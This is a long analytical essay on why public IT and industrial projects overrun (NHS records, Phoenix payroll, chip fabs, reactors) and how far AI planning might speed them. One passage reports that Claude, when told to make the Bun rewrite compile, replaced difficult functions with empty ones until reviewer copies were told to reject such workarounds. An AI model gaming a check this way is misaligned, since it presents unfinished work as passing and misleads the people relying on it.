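In 2002 the British government set out to give every patient in England an electronic record that any hospital or family doctor could open. By early 2004 the Department of Health had divided the country into five regions and signed contracts with four companies to supply them. The hospitals in each region were supposed to replace their own systems with a standard one.

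The department had bought the system before its users agreed on what it should do. A surgeon, a midwife and a psychiatric nurse record different things, and two hospitals may admit the same patient in different ways. A standard screen that suits one profession or hospital forces another to change its working practices. Margaret Hodge, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said in 2011 that the department could have avoided some of the waste by consulting health professionals at the start.

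Accenture gave up its two regions in 2006. Fujitsu's contract ended in 2008 after the two sides failed to agree on new terms. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2011 that the £2.7 billion spent so far on detailed care records had not been value for money. Even where the systems were in place, they could not yet do everything the department had intended. The government announced that September that it would dismantle the programme.

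The programme may not count as an overrun. Auditors put its expected total cost at £12.4 billion in 2006, and by 2013 the department's forecast was £9.8 billion. The cost fell because hospitals received much less than planned. In London, the department renegotiated BT's contract to cover far fewer systems for only slightly less money. A database of cost overruns would record the programme as a success or leave it out because the government ended it early.

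Other parts of the same programme worked. Contractors connected the health service to a broadband network, and by the end of 2007 every acute hospital trust could store X-rays digitally. These jobs needed more equipment than the care records did, but hospitals largely agreed on what an X-ray archive was for. This is good evidence that disagreement did more damage than technical difficulty or physical supply, although patient records are also harder to program.

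### Phoenix

Canada's federal government began replacing its 40-year-old payroll system in 2009. The new one, Phoenix, had to pay about 290,000 people in 101 departments under more than 80,000 pay rules. IBM built it by adapting a commercial payroll product, and *Overspend?* identifies such standard software projects as the kind of public IT project most likely to run out of control.

The auditor general's 2018 report traces the failure to decisions made years before the launch. In 2012 IBM told the public works department that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed some functions, including one for handling back pay, and planned to use fewer people and less time.

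They then cancelled a trial in one department that would have shown whether Phoenix worked in real conditions, and launched the system without testing it as a whole. Meanwhile, the government replaced about 1,200 pay advisers in 46 departments with about 550 people at a new centre in New Brunswick. Many were new to the job, and when errors appeared, too few people knew how to correct them.

The executives knew of serious problems but did not tell the deputy minister, the department's top official, who had no independent source of information. Phoenix went live in two stages, in February and April 2016. By mid-2017, more than 150,000 employees were waiting for pay corrections, and the outstanding errors totaled more than C$520 million. The auditor general called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

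Better thinking could have caught most of the faults before anyone missed a pay cheque. Unlike the health service, Canada already had a system that produced the right answer most of the time, so testers could have fed several years of old payroll data into Phoenix and compared every payslip with the original. AI could do that cheaply and explain each difference. But the executives launched Phoenix knowing it had failed some tests, so a longer list of failures would have helped only if it had reached someone willing to postpone the launch.

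### Scarce thinking or scarce agreement

One can read this record as evidence that thinking is in short supply. Programmers and analysts spend most of their time working out how parts of a system affect one another, and they miss many of these effects. Levi Strauss began a computer project in 2003 with a budget of less than $5 million. Then Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to connect to Walmart's own. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that during the changeover Levi Strauss could not fill orders and closed its three American distribution centres for a week. It eventually took a charge of $192.5 million. An analyst with enough time might have found that dependency at the start. If so, AI that can trace connections without fatigue would help a great deal.

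The other reading is that organisations lack both agreement and a person with the authority to impose it. Hiring more programmers does not settle what doctors want or make an executive pass on bad news. Emirates Bank offers some support for this view. While replacing its core system, the bank announced a merger that doubled the size of the project, but the project still finished only 7 percent late and 18 percent over budget. Its managers refused changes to the scope and split the work into separate modules. A bank can refuse changes more easily than a health ministry can, but a single success picked by the researchers is weak evidence.

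The statistics do not establish why these projects overrun. In both studies, public and private projects had similar overruns or similar tails, which counts against any explanation that applies only to politicians and civil servants. Conflict between departments could still be a cause, since companies have it too. Overruns did not shrink between 2002 and 2014, although programming tools improved. That could mean that tools were not the problem, or that they had not improved enough.

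### Rewriting Bun and GitHub's Copilot software

By 2026, AI had improved enough to make the question easier to test. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The translation passed every existing test after 11 days, and the computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

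He spent about three hours agreeing on rules for the translation, then tried them on three files before starting Claude on all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece, and at least two others checked it for mistakes.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent took longer but was larger, at 800,000 lines (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 separate sets of changes (InfoQ, 2026, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*). One engineer did most of it with support from a team, spending about $120,000 on AI charges and three weeks of his own time (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). He thought a whole team would previously have needed a year or two. GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout.

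| | Bun | Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,000 lines translated | over 800,000 lines written |
| Duration | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| People | one engineer | one main engineer, with a team |
| Earlier estimate | three engineers for a year | a team for one to two years |

These very large gains show that writing code was a bottleneck, but they also depended on having an existing program to copy. If it was unclear how Bun should handle a strange file, Claude could check what the old program did. Bun also had about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks, so Claude could find and correct its mistakes without asking anyone.

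The tests did not cover everything. Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, mostly where the same code behaves differently in the two languages. When told to make the program compile, Claude at one stage replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner fixed this by telling the copies of Claude that reviewed the code to reject such workarounds. According to Engineer's Codex, AI agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour, and building an entirely new system is harder than rewriting one because people often work out what they want by trial and error.

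When a new public system is built, no older program shows how to settle the questions that cause the most trouble, such as whether a temporary doctor in Leeds should be able to read a patient's psychiatric notes from London. Someone with the authority to decide must do so before anyone can test whether the software gets it right, and patients, doctors and hospitals may want different answers.

### What governments have done with AI so far

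Governments have begun to use these tools. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation has shortened software development more than fourfold. That is plausible given the results at Bun and GitHub, but development time does not measure whether the finished system suits its users. *What Alberta found when it pointed 50 agents at its own code* (Friesen, 2026) reports that the government of Alberta, Canada, has set 50 AI agents to work on its own code. Like the two rewrites, this work starts from existing programs.

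Much of what governments struggle with is old code. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft target of one engineer rewriting a million lines in a month, and calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernise several million lines in months. Bun's rewrite has since beaten that pace, at about 1.5 million lines a month. But a government payroll or tax system may have few automated tests, and some of its rules may be known only to the people who run it. AI can write the missing tests from the old system's behaviour, but officials would still have to identify which of its oddities are mistakes and which the law requires.

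To see roughly how much time AI might save on a public software system, suppose that it writes and tests code ten times as fast, and that halfway through the project the users change their minds and half the program has to be redone.

| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree what the system should do | 18 | 18 |
| Write and test it | 30 | 3 |
| Redo half after a change of mind | 15 | 1.5 |
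| Move the records, train staff and switch over | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 75 | 34.5 |

The project takes less than half as long, even though AI doesn't speed up the agreement. About a third of the time saved comes from being able to change requirements faster. When code takes a long time to write, officials have to settle every requirement in advance, and a mistake sets the project back more than a year. With AI, they could give nurses a working version within weeks and correct it as the nurses complain.

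Cheap code could also reduce how much people need to agree on. The National Programme imposed standard systems partly because building a different one for each hospital would have cost too much. With AI, each hospital could have software that fits its own routines, as long as all hospitals stored and exchanged records in the same format. They would still have to agree on that format and on who may see which records. Reaching agreement and moving staff and records to the new system would take 30 of the remaining 34.5 months.

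## New chip factories in Arizona, Ohio and Texas

A chip factory can open late because building it took longer than planned or because its owner chose to wait. Both have happened in the United States since 2021. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is building in Arizona, Intel in Ohio and Samsung in Taylor, Texas.

| Factory | First target for production | Position in early December 2026 |
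|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first in Arizona | 2024 | producing since late 2024 |
| TSMC, second in Arizona | 2026 | production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Intel, first in Ohio | 2025 | production due in 2030 or 2031 |
| Samsung, Taylor | second half of 2024 | trial runs due this month, full production in 2027 |

### From permit to working chips

A company needs a design and permits before it can build. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* notes that American plants must pass state, local and federal reviews first. Builders then put up the outer structure, called the shell, and fit out the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the silicon discs, or wafers, that carry the chips.

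Next, crews install the production machines, which the industry calls tools. Semiconductor Digest describes a large factory with 2,000 tools and about 50 connections to each, or roughly 100,000 in all. Its figures come from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds chip factories. He puts the labour at 30 to 40 million hours and the total cost at more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for only $4–6 billion.

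Finally, engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work. They run wafers through the factory, look for faults, adjust the tools and try again.

| Stage | Example of its duration |
|---|---|
| Permits and design | roughly 8 months in the United States |
| Shell and cleanroom, up to the first tools | about 20 months at TSMC's first Arizona factory |
| First tools to volume production | about two years at the same factory |
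| Raising the yield of a new process | one to two years, partly alongside the other work |

### Building times in the United States and Taiwan

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The factories took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was the fastest at 584 days, while Taiwan took 654 and the Americas 736.

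The American figure has worsened.

| | 1990–2000 | 2010–2020 | Factories in 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 665 days | 918 days | 22 |
| Taiwan | 610 days | 642 days | 27 |

VerWey partly blames permits for slow American construction, but his figures count only the time after construction starts. Reviews completed before then therefore can't explain the 276-day gap with Taiwan in the 2010s, though permits for chemicals and gases can still delay a factory later.

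The figures also include time when owners chose to wait. Intel left Fab 42, a finished building in Arizona, empty from 2014 to 2017. If VerWey's 22 American factories include it, those three years add about 50 days to the average.

Blaschitz reports a larger gap, with an American factory taking 38 months from permits and design to its first wafers, while a very large one in Taiwan took about 20. (The rough figure of eight months for permits and design comes from subtracting VerWey's 30 months of construction from the 38.) One fast factory may not be typical of Taiwan, but Blaschitz plausibly attributes the gap to experience. Taiwanese builders do this work every day, so they can build from drawings with half the detail Western crews need.

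AI could supply the missing detail cheaply, and Blaschitz also wants builders to simulate the whole factory during design. As with reactors, neither the added detail nor the simulation would fully replace practice on site.

### TSMC's first and later buildings

TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said production would slip from 2024 to 2025 because too few workers had the skill to install the equipment. Arizona's building unions replied that TSMC wanted an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Blaschitz's account of Taiwanese experience gives some support to Liu's explanation, although it doesn't show how many skilled installers Arizona lacked.

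The factory then began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, within the year first planned. It hardly overran, but it took about three and a half years to build, twice the Taiwanese average for the 2010s.

The second factory has slipped further. TSMC first planned to open it in 2026. In January 2024 Liu moved the opening to 2027 or 2028 and said that the choice of technology there depended partly on American subsidies. At least some of this delay was therefore probably a business decision. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the current target as the second half of 2027, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) narrows it to the third quarter.

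*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first factory was contributing to profits and that TSMC would start moving tools into the second in the last quarter of 2026. The third is due to get its tools in September 2027. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, the second factory will go from first tools to volume production in about a year or less, compared with about two years for the first.

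Since the first building, TSMC has gained trained staff next door and suppliers who know the site. Demand is also stronger. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that number for Apple alone. But the faster installation is still only a plan, and the first factory's two years are counted from a ceremony in December 2022, when just a few early machines may have arrived. TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026 without announcing when it will open.

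### Intel and Samsung: waiting for customers

Intel announced its Ohio project in January 2022 and broke ground eight months later, according to Newsday. ENR reports that Intel moved the start of production from 2025 to 2027, then to 2030 or 2031. In Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), the head of manufacturing told employees that the company wanted to match production to demand and manage its capital responsibly. Construction would continue "at a slower pace", and Intel could speed it up again if customers wanted the chips. Newsday also attributes the delay to Intel's financial trouble and the departure of its chief executive.

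The hours worked in Ohio also support Intel's account. By January 2025, after about 28 months, crews there had worked 6.4 million hours. At that pace, they would need about 11 years to reach the 30 million hours that Blaschitz gives as the minimum for one large factory, and Intel is building two. Early work needs fewer people, but Intel still seems to have been in no hurry.

Intel also waited to install tools at another factory, Fab 62 in Arizona. It had finished the shell some time before it began installing them in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* gives late 2028 as the date for mass production. Intel had signed a subsidy agreement with the government in November 2024, so it was no longer waiting for one when it postponed the Ohio project in February 2025.

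Intel's decision to cut back on construction may have been a mistake. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. A better forecast of demand might have persuaded Intel to keep building, but a company short of cash can't always act on a good forecast. *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that Intel was still adjusting the Ohio schedule to customer demand in August. *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by October workers had installed a major truss, a steel frame that supports a roof or floor.

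Samsung announced the Taylor factory in November 2021 and planned to open it in the second half of 2024. It then struggled to find customers, and its American subsidy became final only in December 2024. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. By September 2026 customers had reportedly booked all of the factory's capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins*).

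Reports disagree about whether the Taylor factory has started production. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, reported in September that it had. But Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, wrote in November that trial runs across the factory might begin in mid to late December. The September report may have referred to a small part of the factory. EconoTimes (2026), in *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*, expects full-scale production in early 2027.

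Samsung's progress after the Tesla contract suggests that the delay was mainly due to a lack of customers, though the timing doesn't rule out construction problems. That lack may have had a technical cause, because buyers avoid a factory that produces too many defective chips. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that the company's comeback depends on competitive yields and steady output at Taylor. AI that helped Samsung's engineers raise yields sooner could therefore bring in customers sooner.

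### How much AI could speed up chip production

A Samsung engineer who develops AI for chip factories has estimated how AI that did all office work at ten times human speed would affect the whole industry. Over the next two to three years, annual growth in the output of advanced chips would rise from 14 percent to only 16.8 to 18.2 percent, even if capable humanoid robots arrived as well. After three years, the industry would be making 8 to 11 percent more of these chips a year than it otherwise would.

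The engineer is fairly confident about what limits production but calls the 20 to 30 percent figure a guess and doesn't derive it from those limits.

The first limit is the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The engineer puts lead times at 12 to 18 months, including seven to nine months to assemble a machine and set it up in a factory. ASML's suppliers would also have to expand, and precise work such as grinding mirrors takes time.

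The engineer puts ASML's output at about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The quarterly figure is far too high, since ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV machines in all of 2025 and 44 in 2024. The mistake may come from ASML (2026), which lists 66 new lithography machines of all kinds for the third quarter of 2025. The yearly figure was also too high for 2025 but matches the company's plan for 2026.

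| Year | Standard EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 sold |
| 2025 | 44 sold |
| 2026 | about 65 planned |
| 2027 | about 85 planned |
| 2028 | about 110, if ASML expands by another 30 percent |

The table leaves out a few machines of a newer type that prints finer detail. In July, ASML (2026) gave the plans for 2026 and 2027. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the possible increase for 2028.

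These plans are a serious problem for the estimate. If chipmakers had 300 EUV machines in use at the start of 2026, adding 65, then 85, then 110 would expand the total by 22 to 24 percent a year, faster than the engineer's forecast with AI. Chip output would grow more slowly than the number of machines if each chip needed more EUV printing, and ASML (2026) says memory makers are using more of it. Even so, the 14 percent baseline looks too low.

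ASML's machines are also becoming more productive. According to Equibles, the newer model handles 220 wafers an hour, up from 160. The next model is specified at 260, and a stronger light source should allow about 330 by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If ASML ships 110 of the 260-wafer machines in 2028, they will have twice the combined capacity of 65 of the 220-wafer machines. The company can also upgrade some machines that customers already own.

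ASML expects to expand without new cleanrooms, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML (2026) credits the 65 machines planned for 2026 to "a lot of work done on our output". So better organisation can evidently raise the supply of lithography machines substantially, and AI could help with that work.

But the engineer is right that the limit is real. ASML made a net profit of €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it has the money and motive to expand, yet it cannot meet demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML is looking for ways to add more capacity than it has announced. As with gas turbines, ordering earlier mostly moves one customer ahead of another.

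### Months in the factory for each test

The engineer's second argument is about yield. A wafer goes through thousands of steps and can take months to finish. A change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350, and engineers don't understand these interactions well enough to simulate them. Some faults appear only when a factory produces chips in large numbers. Engineers therefore have to make wafers to find out what goes wrong, however good their analysis is.

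Fewer rounds of testing could still save a lot of time. Suppose a new process needs six rounds, each taking three months in the factory and one month of analysis. The work takes 24 months. Instant analysis reduces it to 18. If AI also learns enough from each round to need only four, the work takes 12 months, even though each round still takes three months in the factory.

The wafers could probably move faster too, because they spend part of those months waiting for a free tool, and better scheduling would shorten the queues. Engineers can also try several settings at once or test a few steps separately. These methods already exist, so AI would only be improving on them.

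Higher yields would increase output without new machines. Raising the yield from 60 to 75 percent gives 25 percent more working chips from the same wafers. A new process such as the one at Taylor may have room for a gain of that size. TSMC has less to gain in Arizona, because it brings over processes it has already refined in Taiwan. The gain happens only once for each process.

The remaining limits are materials and physical tests. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and manufacturers run new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that develop slowly. AI could schedule other work during those waits and perhaps find faster tests for the same faults, but it would have to prove that they were reliable.

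The estimate covers the number of chips rather than their computing power. The engineer deliberately leaves out better chip designs and more efficient AI programs, which could both provide more useful computing from the same number of wafers.

The short period is also a reason to expect a low figure. At Blaschitz's 38 months, an American factory whose planning started today would make its first wafers after the engineer's two to three years had ended. A factory built in 20 months, as in his Taiwanese example, could contribute for more than a year if it got its lithography machines.

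## Which causes of delay abundant AI planning would remove

Poor planning contributed to most of the delays in the table below, but it was rarely the only cause. The last column gives the likely result if design, scheduling and forecasting had been free, instant and excellent, and managers had followed the plan.

| Case | Main causes of delay | Kind of cause | Strength of evidence | Effect of excellent planning |
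|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors, 1970s and 1980s | Rules that changed during construction, weak site management | Authority, planning | Moderate: good data, but the two causes are hard to separate | Shortened the delay |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Unfinished design, impossible schedule, inexperienced suppliers and crews | Planning, physical, incentive | Strong on causes, weak on their shares | Shortened it by years |
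| First AP1000s in China | Faulty pumps, design revisions, new safety standards | Information, planning, authority | Moderate: the causes overlapped | Shortened it |
| Flamanville 3 | Hurried start, unfinished design, bad welds, lost skills | Incentive, planning, physical | Strong on causes, weak on their shares | Shortened it by years |
| Snowy 2.0 | Difficult ground, poor site organisation | Information, planning | Moderate: much comes from parties to a dispute | Shortened it |
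| Seattle road tunnel | Damaged boring machine | Planning, on either side's account | Weak: the sides disagree about what broke it | Perhaps removed it |
| Berlin airport | Changing brief, uncoordinated design, bad installation | Planning | Fairly strong | Removed most of it |
| Big Dig | Added scope, omitted work, some design errors | Incentive, planning | Strong on cost, weak on delay | Shortened it by an unknown amount |
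| Phoenix and the National Programme for IT | Skipped tests, users who did not agree | Authority, planning | Strong | Removed most of Phoenix's faults, left the disagreement |
| Gas turbines and transformers | Full factories, makers wary of expanding | Physical, incentive | Strong | Left most of it |
| TSMC's first Arizona factory | Possibly too few skilled installers | Physical | Weak: company and unions disagree | Little overrun to remove |
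| Intel in Ohio, Samsung in Texas | Owners who waited for customers | Incentive | Fairly strong | Left most of it |

The last column is a judgement. The auditors and investigators who studied these projects did not work out how many months each cause added, and some of them had a stake in the answer.

Planning played a part in nine of the twelve rows of the table, incentives or authority in eight, and physical shortages in only four. The software projects failed even though they needed hardly any scarce materials. A different choice of cases would change the counts, but they suggest that people who doubt AI's effect on industry should worry at least as much about incentives and authority as about physical shortages.

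On most of the construction projects, the builders made mistakes that good planners would have avoided, then needed years of physical work to correct them. Once a bad weld is inside a containment wall, even a perfect planner has to wait for workers to cut it out. AI would therefore have been much more useful before construction than during it.

### How one cause leads to another

EDF started building Flamanville with an unfinished design because of its rivalry with Areva, and the rework then took up scarce welders' time. An incentive caused a planning failure, which made a physical shortage worse. AI could not have ended the rivalry, but it could have made the rush to build much less harmful by finishing the drawings sooner.

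AI planning would help less when a promoter wants to start early for political reasons. The premier who began the Sydney Opera House without complete drawings wanted to make the project impossible to cancel. Having the drawings sooner would have helped the builders, but an honest budget delivered with them might have stopped the project.

Planning errors can also set companies against each other. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that finds a mistake in a drawing while making a part. The supplier's factory loses time, crews on site wait for the part, and the owner pays for both, as well as for the corrected drawing and the extra interest. Under fixed-price contracts, the supplier and the crews' employers lose money because of someone else's mistake and have good reason to sue. Vogtle's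 owners and contractors were in court over $58 million of excavation work in 2012, before anyone had poured the first nuclear concrete.

Forsyth and colleagues also estimate how much delay each party causes. In their cost models of an American reactor entering service in 1987, a well-run project took 72 months and a typical one took 98. They attribute about 10 of the 26 extra months to equipment suppliers, 7 to the design and management team, 5 to site subcontractors and 3 to the regulator. If AI had removed only the design and management team's share, the typical plant would have taken 91 months instead of 98.

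That probably understates what planning could do, because suppliers and subcontractors have planners too. The split also depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. For example, they blame the regulator for all rework due to incomplete designs, which fits the 1970s much better than it fits Vogtle.

### A ceiling on the gain from planning

The calculation below is a rough illustration, not a published estimate. Vogtle 3 took just over ten years from first concrete to operation. Its official schedule allowed only about three, which no builder of an AP1000 has come near. This calculation assumes a more generous plan of four years, which is still slightly faster than South Korea's quickest groups of reactors. If perfect planning had removed the whole overrun, construction would have taken four years instead of ten, making it 2.5 times as fast.

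Finishing in much less than four years would require faster physical work, a different design or different rules, because a four-year schedule already assumes that almost nothing goes wrong. A better sequence of tasks might save a few more months.

The gain falls quickly if planning caused only part of the delay. If T is the actual duration, D the delay and p the share of the delay that better planning would remove, construction becomes T / (T − pD) times as fast.

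| Share of the delay removed | Construction time | Speed compared with Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 years | 2.5 times |
| 75% | 5.5 years | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 8.5 years | 1.2 times |

If a project planned for four years takes ten, removing half the delay shortens it to seven years. That increases its speed by 43 percent, less than a third of the 150 percent increase from removing the whole delay.

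Forecasts for the next reactors are closer to the lower rows. Researchers at MIT expected the next two AP1000s at Vogtle to take 80 to 96 months, 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as Vogtle 3, even though engineers had already solved many of the design's early problems. The forecast assumes human planners, so AI might do better, but it suggests that four years is a very demanding target.

The maximum speedup is also smaller when measured from the project's launch instead of the start of construction. Vogtle 3 opened nearly 17 years after Southern Company launched the expansion, according to S&P Global's *With new nuclear unit now operational, Southern turns a major corner* (2023). Taking six years off construction would have left about 11 years, making the whole project only about 1.5 times as fast. But much of the work before construction is design, applications and reviews, which AI could also shorten.

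Finishing projects faster does not always increase how much gets built. If the same crew finishes a reactor in four years instead of ten, it can build 2.5 times as many reactors over its career. But if a project finishes sooner only because it uses more welders, other projects have fewer. The gain also happens only once, since planners can't remove the same delay twice.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on industry

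Davidson and Hadshar expect much more than a 2.5-fold gain. They estimate that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, before robots replace those workers. The threefold gain from better-run organisations is one of three factors in that estimate.

The first factor is a doubling of output per worker. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers in a firm appear to produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Davidson and Hadshar imagine AI watching through cameras and microphones and coaching everyone else to that level or beyond. The second factor is a threefold gain, based on studies of differences between firms, in which a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. The third is a doubling of the number of manual workers, because people whose office work AI has taken over would move to physical jobs.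 Multiplying the three gives twelve, which they round down to ten.

The first two factors probably overlap, since some firms are more productive because they employ better workers. Good firms may also have better machines, which AI cannot supply just by giving instructions. Davidson and Hadshar roughly correct for this by using two standard deviations for firms instead of the three they use for workers.

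The reactor models offer a partial check on the threefold figure. Excluding interest, the typical plant cost 1.7 times as much as the well-run one, a ratio at the bottom of the range for firms. The comparison covers one design in one decade, but it involves the kind of construction an industrial expansion would need. The doubling of manual workers is plausible for jobs people can learn quickly, but much less plausible for nuclear welding, at least in the first year or two.

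Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that regulation and people's ability to adapt will slow the change, but they do not quantify either. In a later stage, they expect robots to do the physical work and build more robots. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, though their appendix also gives "a few years". One of their calculations starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half its physical capital. If all that value went into new capital, the capital could double in two years. They then allow for factories that run day and night under AI's direction.

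This forecast depends heavily on construction time. Suppose the stock of factories doubles every year but each factory takes three years to build. The stock has to grow eightfold in the time it takes to build one factory, so there must be seven under construction for every one in operation. If builders spread the work evenly over the three years, existing factories have to produce about 2.3 times their own value in new factories every year, almost five times as much as American manufacturing's present ratio allows. If construction takes one year, they have to produce only their own value. Davidson and Hadshar point out that builders in a hurry have finished ambitious factories in less than a year. But they estimate that better direction would speed up the doubling only two- to fourfold, instead of by the full sixfold gain from workers and firms, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

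In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. They assume AI that can replace people in most or all tasks, which must include much physical work. They consider it "unlikely" that regulation, shortages of land, energy or capital, or slow automation of physical tasks would prevent such growth. Still, because of these and other objections, they give only about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will happen this century.

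They have a reasonable case on physical capital. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent, so reaching 30 percent would only require doubling the best rate, with AI's help. They also calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land almost a hundredfold before reaching their limits. But such distant limits have little bearing on a four-year wait for a transformer.

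Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the enormous value of AI would give governments strong reasons to remove regulatory restrictions. They cite England's attempt to ban the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, which failed because people smuggled out machines and blueprints. This example is better evidence about the spread of knowledge than about permission to build. A company can't hide the construction of a reactor from the local planning office, although if it can't build in one country, it may build in another.

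Part of their analysis helps to separate the effect of AI planners from the effect of robots. Suppose AI does some tasks at no cost, and everyone who used to do them moves to the share f of tasks that people still do. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that is further below zero when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If half of all tasks remain, output rises fourfold when ρ is −1 and 2.8-fold when ρ is −2. If only a tenth remain and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold.

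So the enormous forecasts depend much more on whether robots can do physical work than on how well AI plans. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) rates robots near the bottom for most kinds of manufacturing, on measures that include dexterity and the ability to combine touch with vision.

Economists also disagree about how much the last bottlenecks would limit growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a result by Jones and Tonetti that automation produces explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in production. The paper argues that the final weak link will be people checking AI's work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

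In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei takes a position between these extremes. He assumes an AI that has no body but can control existing robots and direct people. He lists five limits on what it could do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics. Three of these closely match the physical, information and authority causes of late projects. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but he expects it to find ways around most of them over time, for example by inventing faster experiments or helping to reform institutions.

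That is plausible, but Amodei's essay is mainly about biology, health and society, and it does not estimate how long those workarounds would take in construction. The economist Tyler Cowen, replying on Marginal Revolution, expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human failings and existing laws and institutions will hold AI back more.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) put even more weight on institutions. They expect AI's economic effects to come slowly because companies must first build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. In their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that more capable AI will not remove these barriers. They cite American air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. They say little about robots, but their argument would apply to robots too, since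 organisations would have to adopt them.

The guide also argues that AI tends to speed up parts of the work that were not the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already achieved much of the possible gain. This argument fits gas turbines well, but not Vogtle or Berlin, where planning was a large part of the problem. Earlier technology can't have achieved much of the possible gain in construction, because productivity there has barely risen for decades.

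To make such disagreements more precise, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that researchers pick one technology, state their assumptions about AI, including the number of AI workers and the machines they control, and estimate how long development would take. Epoch AI knew of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. The Samsung engineer's estimate of chip output is a similar exercise for an existing industry.

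For an AP1000, researchers could vary whether robots do the welding, whether the regulator must approve each design change, and whether suppliers have already tested the pumps. The results would be more useful than a single figure for industry as a whole because they would show which assumption matters most.

### Objections to using overruns as evidence

An overrun may reflect a bad estimate more than slow building. This is a serious problem for the 2.5-fold ceiling, which depends on which plan is used. Comparing the actual durations of similar projects avoids this problem.

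| Comparison | Slower | Faster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and well-run American reactors, 1987 | 98 months | 72 months | 1.4 |
| Chip factories in the United States and Taiwan, 2010s | 918 days | 642 days | 1.4 |
| Vogtle 3 and Shidao Bay 1 | 124 months | 64 months | 1.9 |
| Flamanville 3 and Taishan 1 | 220 months | 110 months | 2.0 |

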